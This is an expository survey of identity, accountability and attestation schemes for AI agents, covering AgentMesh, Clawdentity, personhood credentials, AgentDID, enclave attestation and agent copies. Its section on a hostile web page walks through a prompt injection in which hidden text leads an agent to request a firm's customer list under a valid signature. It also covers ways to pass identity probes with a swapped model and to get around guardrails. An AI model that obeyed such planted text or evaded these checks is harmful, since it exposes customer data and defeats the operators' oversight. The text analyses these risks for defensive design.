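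Witnesses bring third parties back into a system meant to work without them, but they have less power than Pilot's registry. They can't sign as the agent or change its key, and an owner can replace uncooperative witnesses as part of a rotation. Someone still has to run the witness servers, which seems excessive for an agent that exists for an hour. For short-lived uses, KERI has identifiers that can't rotate and need no next key, and their owners discard them when they're done.

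### Adoption and use for AI agents

KERI has spread slowly. Smith submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft, *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2023), set to expire in January 2024. According to slides from LF Decentralized Trust, it "bounced around the ecosystem" before settling at Trust Over IP. An agent gains little from a KERI identifier if its peers can't read the log. GLEIF, an international organisation, relies on KERI for its vLEI system, but that system was built for companies and their officers, who sign far less often than an agent does.

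The work on AI agents in 2026 consists mostly of proposals and prototypes. In *AGTP-LEI*, Hood (2026) proposes linking an agent communication protocol to vLEIs. Agent-Anchor attaches a company's credentials to an automated agent so that others can check them during a call. GLEIF describes it as "a prototype, not a deployed product".

GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) has the most detailed plan. A company's finance chief would give a treasury agent a delegated identifier and a credential that lets it exchange currencies up to a set limit for a set time. Before making a payment, the payment provider would check that the agent's authority traces back through the finance chief to the company, and that the payment is within the limit. GLEIF hasn't yet defined the credential's exact format or how payment providers would check it. It also hasn't decided whether an agent could pass its authority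 to another agent or whether a person would have to authorise each agent.

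## AgentMesh and Clawdentity: tying an agent to a responsible person

GLEIF's plan for treasury agents starts with a company officer whose identity is already verified. Most agents have no such officer, and x0x makes the user key optional. Two other designs from 2026 require a person for every agent. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for the AgentMesh toolkit, gives each agent a human sponsor. *Clawdentity* (Vemula, 2026) describes a protocol from the OpenClaw community in which each agent has exactly one human owner.

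Both designs use Ed25519 keys and a central registry. In both, the agent signs rather than the person, so the link to the person is only as reliable as the registry's checks.

### AgentMesh: an email address in a registry

Microsoft requires a sponsor because nobody can hold an AI agent legally accountable, so each of its actions should trace to a responsible person. In an example from the specification, alice@contoso.com sponsors an agent called "data-analyst". Enrolment goes as follows:

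1. A program supplies the agent's name and Alice's email address. The software checks only that the address isn't empty and contains an "@".
2. The software generates the agent's Ed25519 key pair and a random ID.
3. The registry stores the ID, the public key and Alice's address, and rejects the agent if its ID is already taken.
4. Someone may verify Alice, for example by email confirmation or through a company directory. The record marks the sponsor as unverified until then.

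Alice signs nothing, and she may never learn that the agent exists unless someone carries out step 4. The specification's design principles state that accountability "traces to a verified person", but its detailed rules only recommend verification, and only before an agent's trust score rises above the "standard" range. The score, from 0 to 1,000, reflects the agent's past behaviour. A new agent starts at 500, which by default is enough for most actions, so an agent with an invented sponsor can start work immediately.

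Agents can also enrol other agents. Each child inherits Alice's address, and by default there can be ten generations. A child can't have a permission that its parent lacks, and the parent can cap the child's trust score. But the specification doesn't limit the number of children, so Alice could be the sponsor of hundreds of agents she doesn't know about.

Suppose agent B now meets Alice's agent, A. B sends a random number, and A has 30 seconds to return a signed answer. If B can reach the registry, it also checks that A is active and that A's public key matches the record. A's ID isn't computed from its key, so without the registry an impostor could apparently claim A's ID and sign with a different key.

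After this exchange, B has A's ID, name, trust score and permissions, but nothing about Alice. B would see her address only if A also presented its delegation record, which begins with the sponsor's address. Agents sign the links in that record, but a verifier doesn't check the signature of any agent it doesn't know.

To stop A, someone marks its registry record as revoked, which leaves all other agents' keys unchanged. The specification doesn't say who may do this and gives Alice no special right to do it. A's children also fail verification if the verifier checks their delegation against the registry, because every parent has to be active. By default, B can reuse the result of a successful exchange for 15 minutes, so it may keep dealing with A for up to that long after the revocation unless it asks for a fresh check.

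The software can also cut off an agent without any person's decision. By default, an agent loses two points an hour while it receives no positive reports, and a score below 300 cancels its short-lived access tokens. A new agent that sits idle reaches that limit after

(500 − 300) / 2 = 100 hours.

### Clawdentity: an owner's ID in a signed token

Clawdentity's registry gives people IDs as well as agents. Suppose Ravi owns agent A:

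1. Ravi has an ID and an API key from the registry. The draft doesn't describe how the registry checks who Ravi is, though it includes invite codes, which new owners presumably use to join.
2. A's software generates a key pair on A's own machine.
3. Someone uses the API key to request a challenge for Ravi's ID, and the registry returns a random number.
4. A signs a text containing that number, Ravi's ID, A's public key and A's name.
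5. The registry checks the signature and issues an agent token, which is a statement signed with the registry's key. It contains A's ID, Ravi's ID, A's public key and an expiry time.

A thief who steals only the agent token can't use it, because every request also needs a signature from A's key. But the API key is a bearer token, and its use in step 3 is the only evidence that Ravi agreed to own A. Anyone who copied it, including an agent that could read it from a file, could register more agents in Ravi's name. In x0x, the user's key signs the certificate but the agent's key doesn't, so the certificate doesn't show that the agent agreed. A certificate signed with both keys would show that both sides had agreed.

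A and B must then pair before they can exchange messages. One side requests a ticket, which is valid for five minutes by default. Someone passes it to the other side outside the network, perhaps as a QR code, and the other side redeems it. Vemula writes that agents can't approve these pairings themselves. But requesting and redeeming a ticket require only an agent's token and signature, so the protocol can't confirm that a person took part. An agent that can run commands and send email could probably pass on a ticket by itself.

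During pairing, each side also sends a display name for its owner. The name can be any text of up to 64 characters, and nobody checks it.

### What B receives in Clawdentity

B's messages arrive through a proxy, a server that acts for B's owner. The proxy checks A's token, the revocation list, the signature and the time, and then whether A and B have paired. It can read Ravi's ID in the token. B itself receives the message, A's ID and the line `x-clawdentity-verified: true`, so it has to trust its proxy and has no signature to show a third agent.

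The signed text includes the time, a unique number and a hash of the message, but not the name of the receiving server. A dishonest proxy might therefore forward A's request to another agent that has paired with A, and the signature would still verify there for five minutes. Naming the recipient in the message body would prevent this if the receiving side checked the name.

The draft is also inconsistent about who signs. It requires A's private key to stay on A's machine, yet in its example of a complete delivery, Ravi's proxy signs the request to B's proxy. To do that, the proxy would need A's key, which would let whoever ran the proxy sign anything as A.

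Only Ravi can revoke A everywhere. When he does, the registry adds A's token to a signed revocation list, which proxies fetch every five minutes. By default, a proxy that can't fetch a new list keeps using its last one until that list is 15 minutes old. Either side can end a single pairing without affecting A's other contacts.

The list identifies tokens rather than keys. A gets a new token before the old one expires, and the draft doesn't say that the new one cancels the old. A thief with A's key and an earlier, unexpired token might therefore pass a check against the list unless the registry adds every token it has issued to A.

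The draft has no procedure for replacing A's key either. If the key is stolen, Ravi has to revoke A, register a new agent and repeat every pairing. The new agent's token would at least contain the same owner ID, so a proxy that had recorded that ID could match both agents to the same registered owner.

### Signatures and administrators' word

| What B wants to know | Evidence in AgentMesh | Evidence in Clawdentity |
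|---|---|---|
| The sender holds this private key | The agent's signature | The agent's signature |
| The key belongs to this agent's ID | The registry's record | A token signed by the registry |
| The agent belongs to this person | An address that someone entered | The registry's word, in the same token |
| The person is real | An optional check | No check described |
| The agent is still valid | The registry's record | A list signed by the registry |
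| A person approved contact between A and B | No such step | The proxy's record of a pairing |

Only the first row is independent of administrators. The registry's signature on a Clawdentity token prevents anyone else from changing the owner's ID, but the signature would be equally valid if the registry signed a false ID. An administrator who wanted to blame Alice for an agent could enter her address in AgentMesh, and a dishonest registry operator could put Ravi's ID in a Clawdentity token. Neither Alice nor Ravi ever signs anything, so neither could cite a missing signature as evidence of innocence.

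### Five claims about the person behind an agent

The claim that there is a human behind an agent can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may be useless for another. For example, if someone enters Alice's address without asking her, the record names a real person who never authorised the agent.

| Claim | AgentMesh | Clawdentity |
|---|---|---|
| A person exists | Only if someone has verified the sponsor | The registry says so |
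| The person is unique | Possibly, within one company's directory | No, but a proxy can group agents by owner ID |
| The person is named | By an email address, which the handshake doesn't show | Only by an unchecked display name |
| The person authorised this agent | No evidence required | Someone used the owner's API key |
| The person approved this message | No | No |

Email confirmation is weak evidence that a person exists, because many agents can open emails and follow links. A company's staff directory is stronger evidence, because the company has presumably met its employees. In Clawdentity, the IDs of people and agents have the same format, so B can't tell from the owner's ID whether the owner is human.

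AgentMesh can list every agent registered under one email address, and a Clawdentity proxy could count one vote per owner instead of one per agent. Either would have revealed a ratio like Moltbook's 88 agents per owner. But one person can open many email accounts, and the Clawdentity draft has no rule against holding several owner IDs.

A receiver that needs the responsible person's name, perhaps for a contract, would have to ask the AgentMesh administrator who the sponsor is, or ask the Clawdentity registry who holds the owner ID. Neither specification describes how an outsider would make such a request.

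In AgentMesh, an email to Alice could provide evidence that she authorised the agent if it named the agent and its permissions and required her to approve both. An email that only confirms her address shows just that she can read her mail. Even the more detailed email would be sent too early to mention any child agents that Alice's agent later creates.

AgentMesh and Clawdentity both let the agent send everyday messages without a person's approval. If a message does need approval, the receiver has to get separate evidence of it, such as a signature over that exact request made with a key the agent can't use.

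### Proving personhood without a name

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to establish the first two claims without the third. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives nobody more than one credential. The holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. Websites can't link the holder's accounts to one another, even with the issuer's help.

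Several kinds of cryptography can do this. In one, each person has a secret number, which the issuer signs without seeing. Each website has a public number, and the person's pseudonym there is the website's number raised to the power of the secret.

The arithmetic modulo 23 from the toy signatures is enough to show the idea. Suppose a person's secret is 7, a forum's number is 3 and a shop's number is 4. The person's pseudonyms are then

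3^7 = 2 at the forum and 4^7 = 8 at the shop.

If the same person tries to open a second account at the forum, the result is 2 again, so the forum can refuse the account. With realistically large numbers, nobody knows an efficient way to tell that the two pseudonyms come from one secret. The person also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website the issuer signed the secret but reveals neither the secret nor the signature.

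Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use such credentials to vouch for AI agents. If the proof also covered an agent's public key, it would support the fourth claim, that this person authorised this agent, without naming the person. An agent network could also limit each pseudonym to ten agents, so repeating Nagli's registration of 500,000 Moltbook accounts would require 50,000 credentials.

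The proof depends on the issuer's honesty. An issuer could invent 50,000 people and give each one a credential, and the privacy protection would make the fake people hard to find. If a network accepts several issuers, one person may also get a credential from each.

World ID, which launched in 2023, is probably the closest working system. A device photographs a person's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before, and the person then has a different pseudonym in each application. In March 2026 its makers released a trial version of AgentKit, which lets people link their agents to a World ID. In July 2025 Google published code for proving that the holder of a digital identity card is above a certain age without revealing anything else. Such a proof has similar privacy benefits but doesn't by itself stop one person from opening many accounts.

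Neither AgentMesh nor Clawdentity has a place for a personhood proof. An AgentMesh administrator could treat one as verification of a sponsor, but the record would still need an email address. Clawdentity rejects any token with a field that isn't in its specification, so adding a proof would require a new version of the token format.

### Renting and sharing credentials

A person can prove that they are real and unique, then let someone else use the proof. An AgentMesh operator could pay a stranger to confirm an email address, and a Clawdentity user could hand over an API key. A personhood credential is just as easy to lend if its secret is stored in an ordinary file. News reports in 2023 described buyers in China paying people in other countries for World ID accounts.

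A limit on agents per person makes this expensive but doesn't prevent it. If each credential allows ten agents and rents for $5, an attacker would pay $250,000 for 500,000 agents, or 50 cents each, whereas generating that many bare key pairs costs almost nothing. That might be enough to protect a forum vote but not a vote that controls millions of dollars. The $5 price is only an illustration, and it would probably fall if people saw no risk in renting.

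A network can make lending a credential riskier by permanently banning pseudonyms that misbehave. A person who can get only one credential can't rejoin that network under a new pseudonym, unlike a DarkMatter agent with a bad reputation, which can return with a new key. Someone who lends their credential may therefore lose access for their own agents. The network can also periodically ask the person to prove their presence again, though a paid lender could cooperate.

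Privacy makes rental harder to detect. If one buyer uses a rented credential at 100 services, each service sees a different pseudonym, so none can notice the pattern. A named sponsor has more reason to refuse to rent out a credential, since complaints from all those services could lead back to one person. But this deters only people whose names someone has checked, and AgentMesh doesn't require that check.

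### When the operator and the principal are different

Suppose a firm runs purchasing agents for its customers, and one agent acts for a customer called Mina. The firm is the operator and Mina is the principal. "The person behind the agent" could mean Mina or the employee responsible for the system. A seller may need to know about both, because Mina wants the goods, but it is the firm that controls the key and can fix a faulty agent.

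AgentMesh can record both. An employee is the sponsor, and a separate record called the user context gives Mina's ID, optional email address and permissions. The agent can pass this record to others along with its delegated permissions. But Mina doesn't sign the record, so the seller has only the firm's word that she asked for anything. A dishonest firm could order goods in her name, and Mina could falsely deny placing an order.

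When an employee leaves, an administrator can look up every agent that person sponsored, but Microsoft doesn't describe how to transfer an agent to a new sponsor. Until someone edits the record, the person listed as responsible has no control over the agent.

Clawdentity allows one owner per agent and has no separate field for a principal. If the firm's employee is the owner, the token contains no information about Mina, and she can't revoke the agent everywhere. If Mina is the owner, the firm can't revoke the agent everywhere after discovering that the key was stolen from its machine, unless she has given the firm her credentials. Two signed statements, one from Mina about the purchase and one from the firm about running the agent, would describe the arrangement better than one owner ID.

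A personhood credential helps little when the principal is a company, because the seller needs evidence that the company exists and that someone with authority approved the agent, as in GLEIF's system.

### The case for making every agent traceable

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue for records that connect a person's request with what each agent did. In their example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without such records, the traveller can't tell which agent made the mistake and therefore whom to ask for a refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that some financial rules require firms to show who authorised a payment.

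In their design, the user, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records. A shared trace number connects the records, and each record of an action names both the agent and the person it acts for. An independent service stores them, because an agent that holds the only records of its actions can't offer reliable evidence about itself. The records could help the traveller show that the original request was for a cheap fare and that the error came later.

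Ramil and colleagues worry more about dishonest owners, who can run many agents and then deny responsibility for them. They want every agent's authority to come from a human principal and to expire, and they want a deposit at stake before the agent acts. The deposit matters to the dispute over names because a network can take one from someone it knows only by a pseudonym.

### The case for pseudonymous keys

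In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) accepts that liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. But a service can check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. The information that makes an agent trustworthy may also expose the agent's user.

Flanagan also uses a flight as an example. A browser's history might show that someone visited several airline websites, whereas an agent's instructions could show that the person has a medical condition, can't pay more than a certain amount and is going to a job interview that their employer mustn't know about. If several services can connect an agent's activities with one person, they can combine these details even when no single service needed them all.

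*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) keeps names out of the messaging layer. As in DarkMatter, an agent's ID is its public key, so a business can keep an agent's signed statements as evidence without knowing whose agent it is. If a transaction needs a legal identity, the agent can present a separate credential.

Kühlewind and Birkholz, who advocate audit records, share some of these concerns. They warn that their trace number would let services link an agent's activities, and therefore its user's. Records passed between organisations could also reveal who took part earlier and how large the task was. They suggest encrypting the number so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. Conversations could stay in private storage, with only their hashes in a public log.

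### The IETF discussions of November 2026

The IETF took up the question at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. Six months earlier, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested a session to form a working group that would develop common records of who initiated an agent's action and under what authority. The IETF declined the request on 6 July (IETF, *AUDIT*, 2026).

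The November IETF agenda nevertheless included a session with the same name, with 30 of its 90 minutes set aside for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter. The agenda listed privacy under the architecture overview, and its examples ranged from individual users to companies setting up cloud services. These groups have different interests. A company may already be entitled to know which employee started an agent on its own systems, but an airline has no similar claim to know everything about a traveller's agent.

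According to Flanagan, two other IETF groups discussed at a joint meeting whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. One group works on OAuth, a common system for giving programs limited access to accounts, and the other on identifying software across different systems. When an agent starts a second agent to do part of a task, a service might need to identify the software, the running copy or the permission it received, none of which has to include the user's name.

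### How much each design exposes

AgentMesh exposes little about the sponsor to outside peers, because its handshake leaves out Alice's address. Inside the organisation, anyone who can search the registry by sponsor can list all of her agents.

The Clawdentity tokens of Ravi's agents don't contain his legal name, but they all contain the same owner ID. If one agent looks for a new job and another arranges medical appointments, the recruiter's proxy and the clinic's proxy both receive that ID. By comparing records, the recruiter and the clinic can find that one person owns both agents, and if the clinic knows Ravi's name, the recruiter can learn it too.

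The registry could prevent this by putting a different owner ID in the token for each peer and keeping a list of which IDs belong to which owner. It could still identify Ravi after a serious complaint. However, peers could no longer warn each other about a dishonest owner by quoting an ID, and Ravi would have to trust the registry with a sensitive list.

A plain public key has a weaker form of the same problem. If A uses one key everywhere, peers can compare what they know about A, and a single purchase with a delivery address may reveal Ravi's name. Ravi can avoid this by using a separate agent and key for each part of life, but each new key starts without a reputation.

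How much identification a receiver should demand depends mainly on whether it can limit its losses beforehand. A shop that is paid before it sends a $50 order hardly needs the buyer's name. If an agent could leak thousands of medical records, no realistic deposit would cover the harm, and the victims would need a person or company to hold responsible. In that case, it seems reasonable to keep a record of who is responsible that an independent party opens only after a complaint. Requiring every agent to show every peer a name would expose many people whose agents only do errands. A dishonest operator could also satisfy the requirement with an invented address in a system that checks sponsors as lightly as AgentMesh does.

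## AgentDID: checking the agent as well as its key

A registry can list the right key and owner for an agent that has changed since it was registered. The agent's signatures still verify after its operator replaces the language model, rewrites the instructions, clears the memory or starts a second copy.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of the running agent to the usual check of its key. Before two agents work together, one gives the other a small task, and the two can compare their records of the conversation so far.

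### One name, two keys and a set of credentials

AgentDID uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a format from the web-standards body W3C. A DID is a name that points to a public document listing its authorised keys. AgentDID keeps the underlying record on the Ethereum blockchain, so peers don't have to trust a single registry operator such as Pilot's.

Whoever sets up agent A creates two key pairs. The administrative key can change A's document, and the operational key signs A's everyday messages. If a thief copies only the operational key, A's owner can replace it without changing A's name. KERI can also separate these two jobs, but AgentDID, unlike KERI, doesn't commit to the next key in advance, so a thief with the administrative key could take over the name. The sample document contains Ed25519 keys, but the prototype uses ECDSA, the signature scheme used for Ethereum accounts.

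The name doesn't describe the agent, so A collects credentials signed by outside issuers. An issuer is supposed to check where A comes from, what it can do and which rules it complies with. The issuer calls A's tools to see whether they work and runs standard benchmarks on A. In the paper's sample credential, A scores 0.785 out of 1 on a benchmark called AgentBench.

To check which model A uses, the issuer sends A a new prompt and looks for a watermark in the answer, a hidden pattern that the model's developer builds into its text. This works only for watermarked models. A could pass by forwarding the prompt to the model it claims to use, while using a different model for everything else. Even an accurate credential goes out of date when the operator changes the model.

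### Testing the agent before a task

Suppose agent B wants to work with A. The check goes as follows:

1. B sends A a random number.
2. A signs the number and its credentials with its operational key.
3. B looks up A's document and checks the signature and the number. It also checks that each credential is about A, is still valid and comes from an issuer B trusts.
4. B sends a "readiness probe". In the paper's example, A has to summarise a text, get today's date from one tool and compute the text's SHA-256 hash with another, all within a time limit.
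5. If the two agents share an earlier conversation, each hashes its record of it. A signs its hash, and B compares it with its own.

B chooses a new text each time, so A can't reuse an old answer. B can check the text's hash exactly, but it uses a language model to judge whether the rest of the answer fits the tools' output. Comparing conversations reveals when an agent has lost part of its record, perhaps after a restart.

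### Whether a different agent could pass

| Check | What a correct answer shows | Who else could give it |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | Someone can use A's operational key now | Any program with access to the key |
| Credentials | Issuers accepted these claims about A earlier | A with a different model |
| Readiness probe | Something behind the key can do this task in time | Almost any language model with the same tools |
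| Conversation hash | Something behind the key has the same record as B | Any program with a copy of the conversation |

A different agent could therefore pass every check. If A's operator switches to a cheaper model but keeps the key and the conversation, the new model can probably still summarise a paragraph and call two tools. A short script can hash the conversation without the model reading it. The operator could also send the probe to the old model and give the real work to the new one.

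Xu and colleagues offer a proof that an attacker has only a negligible chance of faking A's state. But they define readiness by what B can observe from outside, so any agent that completes the probe in time counts as ready. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can do a job, especially if the probe resembles the job, but it can't establish that B is dealing with the same agent it dealt with last week.

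The conversation hash also can't cover A's private instructions or what A has read elsewhere. B has no copy of these, so the two hashes would never match if A included them.

### How long the checks take

Xu and colleagues tested their prototype on a virtual machine with a 24-core processor, using Qwen language models and Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. They first registered 100 names one after another. Each registration took about 15 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain, and would have cost about 88 cents on the main Ethereum network at average prices for the year to November 2025.

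Between 1 and 50 pairs of agents then ran the whole check at the same time. Each check took about 13.5 seconds regardless of the number of pairs. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, mostly for blockchain queries. The readiness probe took about as long, mostly waiting for the language model. Comparing conversations took less than a second. With 50 pairs, the system completed 3.25 checks a second.

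The steady time is encouraging, but a test of 50 pairs is small for a design meant to serve millions of agents. The 13.5-second delay also matters more for short exchanges than for long jobs. In that time, the processor that Bernstein and colleagues used in 2011 could have checked about 470,000 Ed25519 signatures one at a time.

The experiments measured speed and cost but included no attacks. A useful next test would give agents credentials, swap their models and count how many still pass.

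### A hostile web page and a valid signature

Suppose A researches suppliers for a small firm, and B manages the firm's records.

1. A opens a supplier's web page. Hidden text on the page tells AI agents to obtain the firm's customer list and send it to the supplier.
2. A's model treats this text as part of its task and writes a message asking B for the list.
3. A's software signs the message with A's key.
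4. B checks the signature and finds that it is valid.

A would also pass AgentDID's checks. It can still summarise text and use its tools, and the hostile page isn't part of its conversation with B.

Replacing the key doesn't help, because nobody has stolen it. The instruction is still in A's memory, and A would sign the same request with the new key. The owner has to stop A, delete what it saved from the page and find out what else it has done since reading it.

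Keeping the key in secure hardware wouldn't help either. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that such hardware can't distinguish a request the owner wants from one planted by hostile text.

### Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

Narrow permissions give the most dependable protection in this example. A needs records of past orders from suppliers, so B can let A read only those. A's request for the customer list then fails, however convincing its reasons are. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because a language model could be persuaded to ignore it.

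Some harmful requests fall within an agent's permissions. For example, if A may place orders, a hostile page could cause it to order from the wrong supplier. The owner's software can also compare each important action with what the owner asked for, and ask a person to approve any action that A can't undo.

Sambrook and Sovio tested such checks on agents that sign documents. Without them, planted instructions succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials with three language models. With all the checks in place, none succeeded. If the owner had approved an exact document beforehand, the software compared hashes and refused to sign anything else. If the document didn't exist yet, a person had to approve the signature.

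A language model also judged whether each request matched the owner's original instruction. It accepted a substitute document with a plausible file name in all 60 trials. Such a judge can stop crude attacks early, but the protection has to come from the hash comparison or the person's approval. The person can make mistakes too, and an agent that needs approval for everything saves its owner little time.

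B can also protect itself by treating A's signed text as data rather than instructions, since the signature is evidence only of where the text came from. B's software can reduce a request to fixed fields, such as the action and the records involved, and check them against A's permissions. If B's model needs to read the rest of the message, a label like x0x's may not stop it from following instructions in the text, so B's own permissions should be narrow as well. Otherwise A's message could take control of B, and B could pass the instruction to a third agent under its own valid signature.

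This is a problem for networks that let trusted senders trigger actions, as x0x does. An owner may have had good reason to trust A last month, but A may have read a hostile page since then.

### Attesting to the software behind a key

Hardware attestation can give B evidence of which software A is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that identity software can't provide this evidence by itself. A's software runs in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the operating system can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the hardware hashes the code and settings it loads at the start, then signs that hash together with a random number from the receiver. The signing key traces back to the hardware's manufacturer.

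If the enclave also creates A's Ed25519 key and includes the public half in the signed report, B has evidence that the key belongs to that software. B still has to trust the manufacturer. The report covers only what the enclave loaded at the start, so a web page could still manipulate A later.

B also needs to know what the hash stands for. If A's code is secret, attestation alone shows only that code with that hash ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy in which an auditor inspects the code and vouches for its hash, so B can rely on the audit without seeing the code.

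In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest to only part of the agent. They ran OpenClaw agents in enclaves on Amazon's cloud, where Amazon vouches for the hash. The enclave first loads a public program containing a guardrail, which is software that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. It then loads the developer's private agent, which the hash doesn't cover. A user can confirm, without seeing the agent, that the guardrail screened a particular response.

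In tests by Jin and colleagues, verification caught every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the response. But the developer can replace the private agent without being detected. The guardrail also makes mistakes, and the one they used for content safety missed 46% of unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can study its public code to find ways around it, so they warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

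### Making the program or the weights part of the identity

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BAID, a system that identifies an agent by a cryptographic commitment to its program, such as a hash. BAID produces a zero-knowledge proof that the program matching this identifier ran and gave a certain result. B can check the proof without seeing the program's private data or trusting a chip maker.

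However, many agents call a language model on someone else's servers. That model isn't part of the program, so it can change while the identifier stays the same. But a routine update to the program changes the identifier even if the agent behaves as before.

Suzuki's method ties the agent's private key to a small neural network by computing the network's weights from the key. When the agent registers, a zero-knowledge proof shows that its public key and a hash of its weights come from the same private key. At each later step, another proof shows that a network with those weights did the calculation. The blockchain rejects the step if the hash of the weights differs from the registered one.

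In the longest run of the basic design, the agent completed 166 steps over 2.36 days, and the blockchain rejected none of them. In a separate attack test, the blockchain rejected a substitute network.

However, nobody can train the network without changing its weights and breaking their link to the key. The weights are effectively random numbers, so a language model, which gets its abilities from training, couldn't get its weights this way. One extension lets the agent switch to a new set of weights derived from the same key, but these are random too. Suzuki suggests that an agent built on an outside language model could instead sign a continuous record of its prompts and memory, which would keep its history connected even if the model changed.

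The binding also doesn't protect the agent from hostile input, which can steer the network through a series of valid steps. Suzuki writes that cryptographic identity certifies "provenance, not benignity". Someone who steals the private key also gets the network, and the owner can't move the identity to a new key.

The costs of the four approaches differ widely:

| Method | What B can verify | Reported cost |
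|---|---|---|
| AgentDID | Something with access to A's key can do a sample task now | About 13.5 seconds per check |
| Attestation by Jin and colleagues | A known guardrail screened this response | 25–38% slower, plus 0.1 seconds per attestation; 18.5 times the hourly price of a basic machine |
| BAID | The program matching this identifier ran | Milliseconds to check a proof, plus the work of making it |
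| Suzuki's derived weights | This step used weights derived from this key | About 39 seconds of work on a graphics card per step |

For Suzuki's small network, publishing the weights and letting anyone repeat the calculations would take less work than producing proofs. Proofs are more useful when the network is too large to rerun or its contents are private, but they also take longer to make in those cases.

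### When an upgraded agent is still the same agent

Under BAID, a new program requires a new identifier, whereas a peer that checks only the key treats any software using that key as the same agent.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent by its declared identity, its memory and its own code, including its instructions. All three can change if the changes are authorised and recorded. The language model, machine and chat account are replaceable. The researchers moved a working agent to another machine, switched it from Codex to Claude and changed its chat service, and its identity, memory and task records survived. In a supervised study, five planned round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, also succeeded on the first attempt. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same after a move.

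Which definition B should use depends on what B wants to know. If A promised to deliver goods and its owner then upgraded the model, the promise should still stand, because otherwise the owner could escape any agreement by installing an update. *SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lasting identity, separate from an agent's keys and software, so that past actions stay attached to the agent when those change. The paper's own software doesn't yet do this fully.

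A's reputation for good work is different, because it came from the old model and instructions. After an upgrade, B should treat that record as weaker evidence and test A again before giving it important work. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) measures how closely an agent's behaviour fits its declared identity, and distinguishes this from proof that two runs belong to the same party. A thief's copy could behave exactly like A, and an upgrade could change how the real A behaves.

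B also has to find out that A has changed. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents publish signed descriptions of their current abilities, with a version number and a short expiry time. In a simulation in which agents changed often, about 82% of jobs succeeded when descriptions expired after 5 seconds, compared with 52% after 60 seconds. A dishonest operator could still sign a false description, so the paper recommends test tasks for moderate-risk jobs and attestation for high-risk ones.

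### When two copies share a key

Suppose A's owner copies its files to a second machine and runs both copies. They have the same name, key and memories, so each has an equal claim to A's past. One might then accept B's offer while the other rejects it, and both answers would have valid signatures. If each copy's software enforces a spending limit of $100 a day and counts only its own purchases, the two can spend $200 a day between them.

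Zhao and Zhao's scheme allows only one copy of an agent to act with the agent's authority. When an agent moves, its software stops the old copy, saves its state, checks the new copy and only then activates it. Each handover also raises a counter, so software that follows the scheme rejects work from a copy with an old number. But because the scheme depends on cooperation, a rogue copy with working credentials can keep acting until outside services refuse it or the owner revokes those credentials.

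Attesting to the code doesn't distinguish copies of an agent, since they all run the same program. Suzuki's method doesn't either, because the same key always produces the same network. According to *AI Identity*, nobody can guarantee that only one instance exists without tying it to hardware, for example with a key that a chip creates and never releases.

An owner who wants several copies of agent A can give each copy its own key and sign a statement linking that copy to A. B can then hold the owner to promises A made before it was copied, judge each copy by what it does afterwards, and count all the copies as one voter.
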